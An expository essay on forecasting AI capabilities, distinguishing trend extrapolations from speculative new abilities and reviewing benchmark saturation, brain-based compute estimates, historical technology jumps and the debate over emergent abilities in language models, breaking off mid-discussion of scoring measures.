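# Telling likely near-term AI capability gains from speculative new capabilities

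## What makes a predicted capability an extrapolation or a speculation

A forecast about artificial intelligence is an extrapolation when a forecaster makes it by extending a series of past measurements beyond the range in which they were made. Forecasters can do this when they predict that AI systems will do their current tasks better or more cheaply. For example, if an agent (a program that uses tools and acts with little supervision) now fixes most of the bugs in a test, a forecaster can extend its past scores to predict that it will fix nearly all of them next year. Other forecasters predict that systems will do things no system has done, such as learning a profession from a few weeks at work. There is no series of past measurements for that ability, so the forecast is a speculation until someone finds other evidence for it.

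The forecasts that matter here are near-term ones, about the one to three years after the forecaster makes them.

### How developers build models and test them

Most current forecasts concern general-purpose models, which handle many kinds of task. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, a neural network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections to reduce its errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

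Developers then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. If software can quickly check the result of a task, such as a sum or code that must pass tests, the task is verifiable and the software can also assign the reward automatically. Assessing the result of a judgement task, such as choosing a research direction, requires an expert or a long wait.

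Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs use more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year.

Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One familiar benchmark, MMLU, consists of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Leading models score over 90% on it, so researchers call it saturated, meaning that it no longer separates those models well.

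### What it means for a system to have a capability

A high score on an exam benchmark is not enough to establish what a model can do. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), proposes that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". (The quotation marks are theirs; the account does not assume that models are agents.) To test such a claim, an evaluator has to choose a set of test cases and define success for each. This is trivial for adding two-digit numbers but open to dispute for most abilities. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man asked to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the examiners show him only Yuan vases, his success is evidence about Ming vases only so far as the two kinds are alike. They also count the software around the core network as a background condition of the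 test, so a claim about what a model can do is incomplete unless it specifies that software.

Here, a capability is a kind of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate under stated conditions. Demonstrated competence is a capability that someone has measured or reliably observed in an existing system. A new capability is one that existing systems lack or have only at a success rate near zero.

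A forecast that a system will have a capability doesn't cover whether anyone will use the system. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates the moment a capability exists from its deployment and from its effects on society. Language models largely drafted this review from the research organisation RAND, and the researchers checked it. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. So a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

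### Possible, plausible and probable

*The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) classifies futures using terms from futures studies. A future is possible if it might happen given knowledge that nobody yet has; Voros's example is warp drive. It is plausible if it could happen on our present understanding of physical laws and social processes, and probable if it is likely to happen, usually judged from current trends. Every probable future is therefore also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. The narrowest category is the projected future, the single path that continues the past.

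Voros stresses that these are subjective judgements made at a particular moment, and that the same idea can change class. The Moon landing went from "preposterous" to "projected" and then became history. AI forecasts change class in the same way, but faster. His "probable" class combines how likely an event is with whether a trend points to it, but a forecaster of new capabilities needs to keep these separate.

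### Five steps away from what systems have shown

Bengio and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted taxonomy of AI capabilities. The working scale below orders claims by how far they go beyond what AI systems have been shown to do. The examples all come from software, where measurements are most plentiful.

| Step | What the forecast adds to demonstrated competence | Example |
|---|---|---|
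| 1 | The same task, more reliably or cheaply | An agent fixes bugs with fewer failures |
| 2 | Longer or harder cases of the task | It completes a 40-hour task instead of a 10-hour one |
| 3 | A neighbouring kind of task | It runs a project whose client keeps changing the goal |
| 4 | A task on which systems now score near zero | It decides which product is worth building |
| 5 | A task that needs a method nobody has shown | It learns a firm's trade on the job from a few weeks' experience |

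To predict more reliable bug fixing, a forecaster needs only the success rate on a task that agents already complete, and how that rate has changed. The 40-hour task is a larger step than it looks, because agents lose track of their progress on long tasks, and something as small as a website pop-up can derail the whole job. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues report that models that completed half of the software tasks that take a person 2.5 hours completed fewer than a quarter of the four-hour ones. Newer systems can complete much longer tasks. A 40-hour task is still measured on the same scale as a 10-hour one, so forecasters can extrapolate from past results.

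The record is less useful when the client is restless. According to Bengio and colleagues, the tasks behind such measurements differ systematically from real software work because they lack "messy" features such as incomplete information, limited resources and the need to coordinate with others. A project whose client changes the goal every week has most of these features. Good results on tidy tasks are still some evidence, since much of the project is coding, but results on longer tidy tasks will not show how much of the skill would transfer.

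Deciding which product to build is a judgement task. Any chatbot can name a product, but the forecast is that its choices would turn out well, which a firm learns only after building the product and trying to sell it. Automatic rewards are of little direct help in training this skill. Bengio and colleagues list strategic planning among the fields where answers are hard or impossible to verify, and where training models on machine-made examples risks compounding their errors. Placing the example at step 4 is partly an assumption, because that step implies a score near zero on some test, and a convincing test of product choice would need sales figures.

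Learning a trade on the job is a different case. A new employee learns from a few weeks of scattered experience while working and retains it, whereas developers can update a deployed model by training it further or connecting it to databases of recent facts. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, wrote four scenarios for AI in 2030, reproduced by Bengio and colleagues, that differ in how well systems learn on the job. Systems still lack robust abilities to learn new skills if progress stalls or slows. They can "learn on the job" to some extent if progress continues at its recent pace, and they learn seamlessly during use if it accelerates. In the scenario of continued progress, the ability could come from extending existing approaches or from a new invention. If extending existing approaches were enough, the example would belong lower on the scale.

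These placings are illustrative and change as systems improve. A higher step means there is less evidence to extrapolate from, not that the capability will arrive later.

### Why the line is hard to draw

Whether a predicted capability is an extrapolation or a speculation depends largely on how broadly the forecaster describes the task. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Some months later, Bengio and colleagues still listed mathematics that requires novel insight among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do. Settling an open problem was at that time a harder case of demonstrated competence if the capability is described as "does mathematics", but a new capability if it is described as "settles an open problem". Both descriptions are correct, so a forecaster can choose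 between them to make a prediction sound cautious or bold.

One remedy is to write the scope into the claim. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) offers the form

f|<sub>A</sub> ≈ g,

which reads "model f has capability g over domain A". With A on the page, a reader can see whether a result on competition problems has quietly become a claim about research. The name of a benchmark is a poor substitute for A. As *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out, one broad knowledge benchmark may mix recall of facts, distinctions between concepts, common-sense judgements and reasoning in several steps, while questions from quite different benchmarks may call for the same operation. A rising total can therefore come from better recall alone. Extending that total to tasks that need reasoning would be a jump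 to a neighbouring task, disguised as more of the same.

Wording can shift forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Part of that 69-year gap reflects a real difference between the two milestones, since automating all labour also requires firms to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training who look at the same data still disagree substantially when the definitions are held constant.

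The success rate in a predicted capability matters as much as the description of the task. For the best systems of late 2025, Bengio and colleagues report a task length of just over two hours at 50% success and about 25 minutes at 80%. Whether those systems could do an hour's programming therefore depends on the success rate the employer requires.

A success rate near zero is hard to distinguish from a rate of zero. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, calculates how high a model's true success rate could be after repeated failures. If the true rate on a problem is p, the chance of failing K times in a row is (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>, which stays above 5% until p reaches roughly 3/K. After 128 attempts with no success, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The paper treats problems below this bound as effectively out of reach and calls problems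 "feasible" only if a model solves them by a clear margin, with an unstable zone in between.

The cut-off is reasonable for studying training, but it doesn't give a forecaster proof that a capability is absent. At a success rate of 2.3%, a hundred independent attempts produce at least one success about 90% of the time. That may be good enough for a verifiable task, where software can pick out the correct attempt, but it would be worthless for product choice, because nobody could tell which of the hundred suggestions was good.

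Whether a prediction is an extrapolation also depends on whether anyone has measured the ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (displaying it successfully in a test). A model can have a capability but fail to display it when the prompt is clumsy or the tools are missing. Bengio and colleagues therefore find it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something. Some abilities have no good test, so the lack of results reflects what researchers chose to measure as much as what models can do.

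### Support and probability

"Speculative" here describes how much support a claim has, not how likely it is to be true. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation, question answering and reading comprehension. Someone who predicted in 2016 that one system would do all five within a decade would have been right, despite having little to extrapolate from.

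Extrapolations can fail too. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Someone who extended that trend in 1960 would have had thirty years of good data and still been badly wrong.

Both cases were picked with hindsight, so they show that such things happen but not how often. Ng's table in particular draws attention to surprises that arrived, and nobody keeps a similar table of those that never did. Erdil draws a stronger conclusion from the table. He thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, while reasoning from a task's intrinsic difficulty is much better for tasks it does very poorly or not at all. However, his warning against anchoring on present abilities is about horizons beyond a few years, and the table spans nine years. Over one to three years, the case for extrapolation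 is stronger than his title suggests, at least for the lower steps of the scale.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

A forecaster can use first principles and the history of technology to ask whether anything rules a capability out and how hard it should be to achieve. Experiments on models of different sizes provide evidence on whether abilities are emergent, meaning absent in small models and present in large ones, and whether faint signs in today's models are enough to predict a score that is still near zero. Elicitation, which uses better prompts, tools or further training to bring out an ability, helps establish whether a model already had it. Trends over time show how fast demonstrated competence is growing. One such trend is in the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate. Forecasters can check whether that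 growth reaches real jobs by observing systems at work. Scored forecasts show how often people who made such predictions were right. Readers can use scenarios to work out what would follow if several new capabilities arrived together, but not to determine whether they will.

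## Arguments from first principles and from the history of technology

If no AI system can do a task at all, a forecaster has no past scores to extrapolate from. One alternative is to estimate how hard the task is from what the human brain needs to do it. Another is to count how often past technologies jumped ahead of their trends.

Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, recommends that forecasters start from the brain when considering tasks that AI cannot yet do passably. He thinks that relying on past results leads them to picture future AI as current AI with lower costs and fewer mistakes, able to take on neighbouring tasks at most.

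### Forecasts that took the current method for granted

One of Erdil's examples is an influential 2013 paper by Frey and Osborne on which jobs computers could take over. They assumed a computer could do only what a programmer could spell out as rules, so a job looked safe if nobody could write its rules down. Deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns patterns from examples, removed that limit over the following decade.

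Between 2012 and 2019, the leading AI systems mostly learned from labelled examples to predict the labels of new examples. Economists began describing AI as a "prediction machine" that would lower the cost of prediction, and the description became popular. Developers then built systems that write and draw.

Andrew Ng's 2016 table, from the same period, includes no programming or mathematics. The article it appears in, *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016), is more careful than the table suggests. Ng wrote that almost all recent progress came from software that turns an input into a simple response, such as a photo into a tag. He said a breakthrough might make higher levels of intelligence possible, but he saw no clear path to one. His rule of thumb was that if a person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or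 soon.

These are odd examples of extrapolation, because none of them extends a series of measurements. Frey and Osborne, like Ng, took their theory of what makes a task hard for a computer from whichever method worked best at the time, and both theories failed when the method changed. Erdil's own approach also needs a theory of difficulty, so he runs a similar risk, although a theory that starts from the brain depends less on which software methods are currently popular.

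The long-range forecasts he cites don't settle which approach is better either, because the dates they predict haven't arrived yet. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human-level abilities in twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, combined this with the steady improvement of computer chips, and predicted human-level AI for 2029.

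### How a fixed list of tasks limits a growth forecast

Erdil's main target is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil rebuilds it from four inputs. Language models could automate about 20% of tasks in the United States, measured by wages. Only about 23% of those would be worth automating, a figure from a study of computer vision. AI saves about 30% of the labour cost on the automated tasks, and labour makes up about half of their total cost, so the total saving on those tasks is about 15%.

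Multiplying the first two figures gives the share of tasks that become cheaper, 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%. If a task costs 85% of what it used to, the same money buys 1/0.85 = 1.176 times as much of it, a gain of 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%.

The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, puts the gain in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) at no more than 0.66% over ten years, and argues that even this could be too high. Its method combines the share of tasks affected with the average cost saving. Applying that method to Erdil's rounded inputs, with the 15% saving in place of the 17.6% gain, gives 0.69%. Most of the gap between the two totals therefore comes from using the gain instead of the saving.

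The disagreement is over the 20%. Erdil considers the calculation reasonable for a technology he calls "LLMs, but better" (LLMs are large language models), but he expects AI to take on many tasks within ten years that it cannot do at all today. If new abilities raised the share of tasks from 20% to 60% and nothing else changed, the total would triple to about 2%. If all of those tasks also became worth automating, it would reach 9%. So even if Erdil is right, new abilities alone would not make the formula's total dramatic. Firms would also need to find the machines cheap enough to use, and the formula leaves out any new products that AI might make possible.

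### Estimating difficulty from the brain

The brain already does the tasks that AI cannot, so whatever the brain uses must be enough. Erdil lists four things that would together suffice to build a neural network for any cognitive task that people can do:

1. Computing power of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second while the network runs, which is a rough estimate for the brain.
2. About 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training compute, because a person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30.
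3. A training algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, since the genome has to hold the brain's version, and one that a search resembling evolution could find with far less than 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP. That ceiling comes from thermodynamic limits on how much useful computation evolution could have done.
4. As much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime.

Developers already have the computing power they need and, for most tasks, the data. The largest training runs passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 2023. AI systems still did worse than people in many fields when Erdil wrote, so he concludes that developers lack the right algorithm.

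Nobody knows how much computation it will take to find one. Erdil assumes that the amount lies somewhere between what developers have already spent, probably 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, and the evolutionary ceiling of 10<sup>45</sup>. He also assumes that each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the answer, which statisticians call a log-uniform distribution. If C is the amount spent so far and G is the factor by which it grows, the chance of finding the algorithm is

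P = log<sub>10</sub> G / (45 − log<sub>10</sub> C).

Erdil expects the total compute developers have used to grow about a thousandfold, or three tenfold steps, by the end of the decade. If they have used 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP so far, fifteen steps remain, which gives a 3/15, or 20%, chance of human-level AI by 2030. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong.

His range for past spending spans a factor of ten thousand, but the answer hardly moves across it:

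| FLOP spent so far | Tenfold steps left | Chance after thousandfold growth | After halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 19 | 16% | 8% |
| 10<sup>28</sup> | 17 | 18% | 9% |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 15 | 20% | 10% |

The other inputs matter more. With 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP already spent, lowering the ceiling to 10<sup>40</sup> would raise the 20% to 30%, and growth of only a hundredfold would cut it to 13%. The shape of the distribution matters most. If every FLOP up to the ceiling were equally likely to find the algorithm, the chance would be about one in a trillion. Few people would defend that assumption, but it shows that the 20% comes largely from counting in tenfold steps. A forecaster who thinks researchers can skip most of evolution's work should put more weight on the near end of the range and will get a much higher number.

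Erdil thinks the true chance is significantly above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running the model. The chance could also be lower, because the formula counts all AI computation as a search for new algorithms. If much of it trains networks of similar design, the formula overstates how much developers are exploring.

If the thousandfold growth came at a steady rate over five years, the chance of matching the brain across all abilities, after halving, would be only about 2% in the first year and 6% in the first three. But a single new ability, such as choosing which product to build, may need much less, and the formula gives no figure for it.

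Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, objects to this style of estimate. She quotes a philosopher's report that judged 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second to be probably enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. In her view, this wrongly assumes that intelligence is all in the brain, when research on embodied cognition suggests that thinking also depends on the body and the emotions. If she is right, the main problem for Erdil is his fourth condition. Over a lifetime, people learn partly from the results of their own actions, and a developer can't get an equivalent simply by collecting more text.

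Mitchell's objection is a reason to think human-level AI will be harder to build, but it doesn't show that anything rules it out. Brains are physical systems that do these tasks, which is good evidence that the abilities are attainable but poor evidence about when. The same evidence was available in 1960, when the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Developers have since acquired the computing power on Erdil's list, which removes one reason to expect a long wait, but finding the algorithm could still take a short or a long time.

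People easily lose sight of that uncertainty once they start discussing what an attainable ability would lead to. In 2007, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained that writers on the ethics of nanotechnology begin with "if this were possible, then we would face such a problem" and soon treat the problem as something that demands attention now. Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that ethicists should not exclude speculative cases from the debate, since how much attention a case deserves also depends on what is at stake. The two points are compatible, because high stakes are a good reason to study an ability that may never arrive but don't make it any more likely to arrive.

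### Which abilities should come first

First principles may be more useful for predicting the order in which abilities arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, because the senses and muscles have been evolving for a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a recent and thin addition.

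Erdil infers that AI should first match people at tasks where it has more data than they do and where evolution has prepared them less. Scientific reasoning fits this description well. An influential 2023 study of jobs by Eloundou and colleagues treated scientific skill as a sign that a task would be hard for language models, and Erdil draws the opposite conclusion for AI in general.

Mitchell uses the same paradox to argue that people underestimate the work ahead because they are unaware of how much their own minds do. She criticises Ng's one-second rule because much of what people do in under a second relies on unconscious perception that is very hard to reproduce. In 2021 she listed making sense of a scene, holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the hardest challenges for machines.

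The paradox has had mixed success as a forecasting tool. Chatbots now hold conversations with millions of people, although Mitchell could fairly ask how much they understand. Walking along a pavement among people is still a problem for robots. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Brooks (2026) expects walking humanoid robots to remain too unsafe to work near people until at least 2036, unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical system.

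### Does early success count as progress?

The forecast that AI will get better at coding and mathematics but learn nothing else is a strong prediction, though it may sound cautious, because it requires a recent pattern to stop. In 2021, AI systems could write only short snippets of working code and could not do arithmetic reliably. They now write software on their own and answer open questions in mathematics. Extending this pattern, rather than only the scores on existing abilities, gives reason to expect that AI will gain new abilities.

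This is a good argument against assuming a fixed set of skills, but it is much weaker support for any particular new skill because it doesn't show which one comes next. It also has a selection problem, since people remember the abilities that arrived. Mitchell's history of the field includes predicted abilities that did not arrive. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving Teslas within a year.

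Mitchell traces such mistakes partly to what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called the first-step fallacy. This is the belief that any improvement in a program, however small, is a step along a continuum that ends in general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a Moon landing. The monkey did get higher, but no amount of climbing would get it to the Moon. Similarly, a system that completes longer and longer coding tasks may be no closer to being able to identify which product is worth building.

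The fallacy is easiest to see in systems built for one purpose. One of Mitchell's examples is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which people hailed as the first step of an AI revolution. She also cites a commentator who in 2019 called work on OpenAI's language models a step towards general intelligence. Later OpenAI models could write software and solve olympiad problems. The tree-climbing comparison fits language models less well than chess programs because language models have become much broader, though these gains may or may not continue as far as general intelligence.

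Critics of AI can also be too confident about what it cannot do. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Engineers have since built robots that play it. Dreyfus had a sound point about the limits of what early success proves, but a forecaster needs separate evidence to claim that something cannot be done.

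Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, describes a related mistake. When people see a person do something well, they can guess what else that person can do, and they make the same guess about machines. Brooks calls this confusing performance with competence. By competence he means the understanding that usually comes with a skill in humans, which is broader than a measured success rate on one task. His example is a program that correctly labels a photo as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who could do this would also know where the baby was, and would notice if someone had made the picture from a jumble of baby parts. The program of 2015 could do neither, and it was no help to a robot trying to pick the baby up.

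Developers have since closed part of that gap by building systems that can outline each object in a picture. This took further work, though, and Brooks's point was that no one could tell from the labelling score how much would be needed. Anyone who extends a forecast to a neighbouring task should be able to explain why the two skills would go together in a machine, without relying on the fact that they go together in people.

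The names researchers give to programs and benchmarks add to the confusion. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", and suggested that they try "G0034" and see whether anyone was still convinced that the program understood. Mitchell makes the same complaint about benchmark names such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When machines beat the human scores on these tests, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers understood language better than people did.

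Brooks has also expressed his scepticism in dated predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of them about robots, self-driving cars and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. In the 2026 scorecard he judges that they held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He had predicted that a new "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that the key paper behind it already existed. Language models fit both parts of that prediction, but he admits he had no idea they would be what emerged.

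Later in the year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks declared two of his robot predictions correct 18 months early. He had predicted that, before 2028, no one would deploy a robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, or one that carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door. He sees no convincing demonstration of either. Brooks scores his own predictions, and a "no earlier than" prediction comes true whenever a technology is late, so the record favours a sceptic. The record is still useful because companies were promising much earlier dates for some of these technologies.

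### Jumps in past technologies

Erdil expects AI to make many sudden advances over a decade. His example is the leap in mathematics scores when developers let models do more computation before answering. The history of technology is a rough check on how common such leaps are.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for abrupt advances in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years early it came, compared with the earlier trend. For example, if a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made a hundred years' worth of progress in five, so the jump was 95 years. The investigation counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of a hundred years or more large. It called a jump robust if, in the researchers'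 judgement, it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

They found 88 jumps in 20 of the 38 trends, produced by 63 events. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. One was the first nuclear weapon. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight had risen from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT, and the bomb raised it to about 4,500 times.

These figures overstate how often technology jumps, because the researchers chose trends that they thought might contain jumps. AI Impacts therefore treats the results as a loose upper bound. Even in these trends, large robust jumps accounted for only about 14% of total progress on average and occurred about once per thousand years of each trend. At that rate, the chance of one in any three-year period would be about 0.3%.

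That number shouldn't be applied directly to AI, because many AI benchmarks have existed for only a few years, and a hundred years of progress at the previous rate would be an extraordinary amount. A model that arrived two years ahead of its trend would ruin a three-year forecast but fall well below the study's ten-year minimum. The study found no ten-year jump in either of its two AI trends, chess ratings and image-labelling errors. But AlexNet, the 2012 image system that helped start the deep-learning boom, was a few years ahead of its short trend.

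The size of a jump also depends on what people measure. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. This was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits the earlier data better. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. Scores on a benchmark that tests one narrow skill may jump for the same reason, even if the broader usefulness of AI grows smoothly.

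Jumps often came with a lasting change in growth rate. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate at some point, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees AI jump ahead of a trend should also reconsider how fast the trend will rise afterward.

Some of the jumps were predictable. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the record ocean liners of 1909, but it could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes gained speed and range over the next sixteen years, and the first to cross without stopping, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record for crossing the ocean jumped, although aeroplanes had improved step by step.

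Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer case, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace argues that someone watching rocket speeds climb in the 1950s could have forecast the jump. That person would have known from physics roughly what speed a rocket needed. For most of the abilities that AI systems lack, nobody has worked out an equivalent figure.

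## Experiments on whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Forecasters can look for early signs of a new ability by testing language models of several sizes on the same task. If scores rise steadily with size, forecasters can extend the trend to larger models, but if scores stay at zero and then jump, results from small models give no warning. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often such jumps occur and what causes them. The experiments from before 2025 used models that are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the arguments about measurement still apply.

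### Flat scores that suddenly rise

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the terms used in this dispute. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and extending their scores could not have predicted it in larger models. On a graph of score against training compute, the line for an emergent ability is flat at the level of random guessing and then rises steeply.

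They collected results from five families of models built by OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. In most of the tests, the model saw a few worked examples in its prompt and then had to answer a new question. These are some of the points at which scores first rose above chance:

| Task | Model family | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
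| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Telling which sense of a word a sentence uses (Word in Context) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

All of these lie far below the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of the largest recent training runs.

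GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the Word in Context test, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM, which also reads in one direction, later beat chance using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, so the earlier score did not mean that the task needed a new method.

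The compute thresholds depend on the model family and how it is trained, as well as on the task. Wei and colleagues report that training models to follow written instructions made small models worse and helped only at about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but other researchers soon got the same benefit in smaller models of a different design. Better data also lowers the threshold. Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) later beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, with less training compute.

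### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring rules were part of the explanation. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer hides any progress on parts of the answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this suspicion into a mathematical model and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. Its cross-entropy loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct one, so the loss falls towards zero as p approaches 1. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

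loss = (N/c)<sup>α</sup>, with c positive and α negative,

which gives

p = exp(−(N/c)<sup>α</sup>).

If an answer needs L correct tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p<sup>L</sup>. The same formula works for steps in a longer task. With 20 steps, it gives:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
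| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, while the share of fully correct answers rises about seventyfold. A small test makes the start of the curve look even flatter. At an accuracy of 0.70 per step, only about one answer in 1,250 is fully correct, so a model would probably score zero on a 200-question test.

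The steps can also be skills rather than tokens. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes a 2023 result in which individual skills improve smoothly, but an ability that combines several of them looks emergent because their success rates multiply.

To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, scores on problems with longer answers jumped as the models grew. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than chance.

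They also looked at the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks. Over 92% of these appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other, for multiple-choice questions, gives full marks if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and none otherwise. On tasks where the scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice rule, the jumps disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

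Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of various sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the improvement looked abrupt. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved gradually, but the improvement looked abrupt when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

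The image experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but some jumps in language models may have other causes. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that some emergent abilities are real.

### Is the smooth measure the right one?

Some of the evidence fits the scoring explanation better than it first appears to. A survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cites a 2022 result on adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, these scores correspond to accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. For each tenfold increase in size, per-digit accuracy rose no faster between the two larger models than between the two smaller ones. The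 result also includes no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how accuracy changed between those sizes.

Accuracy per digit, however, may not be what anyone wants. Berti and colleagues give the example 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, so its edit distance is small, but its answer is off by 7,000. The score can improve without the model becoming any more useful for arithmetic. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that the dispute depends on what a measure shows about mastery of the task as well as on the measure's mathematical form.

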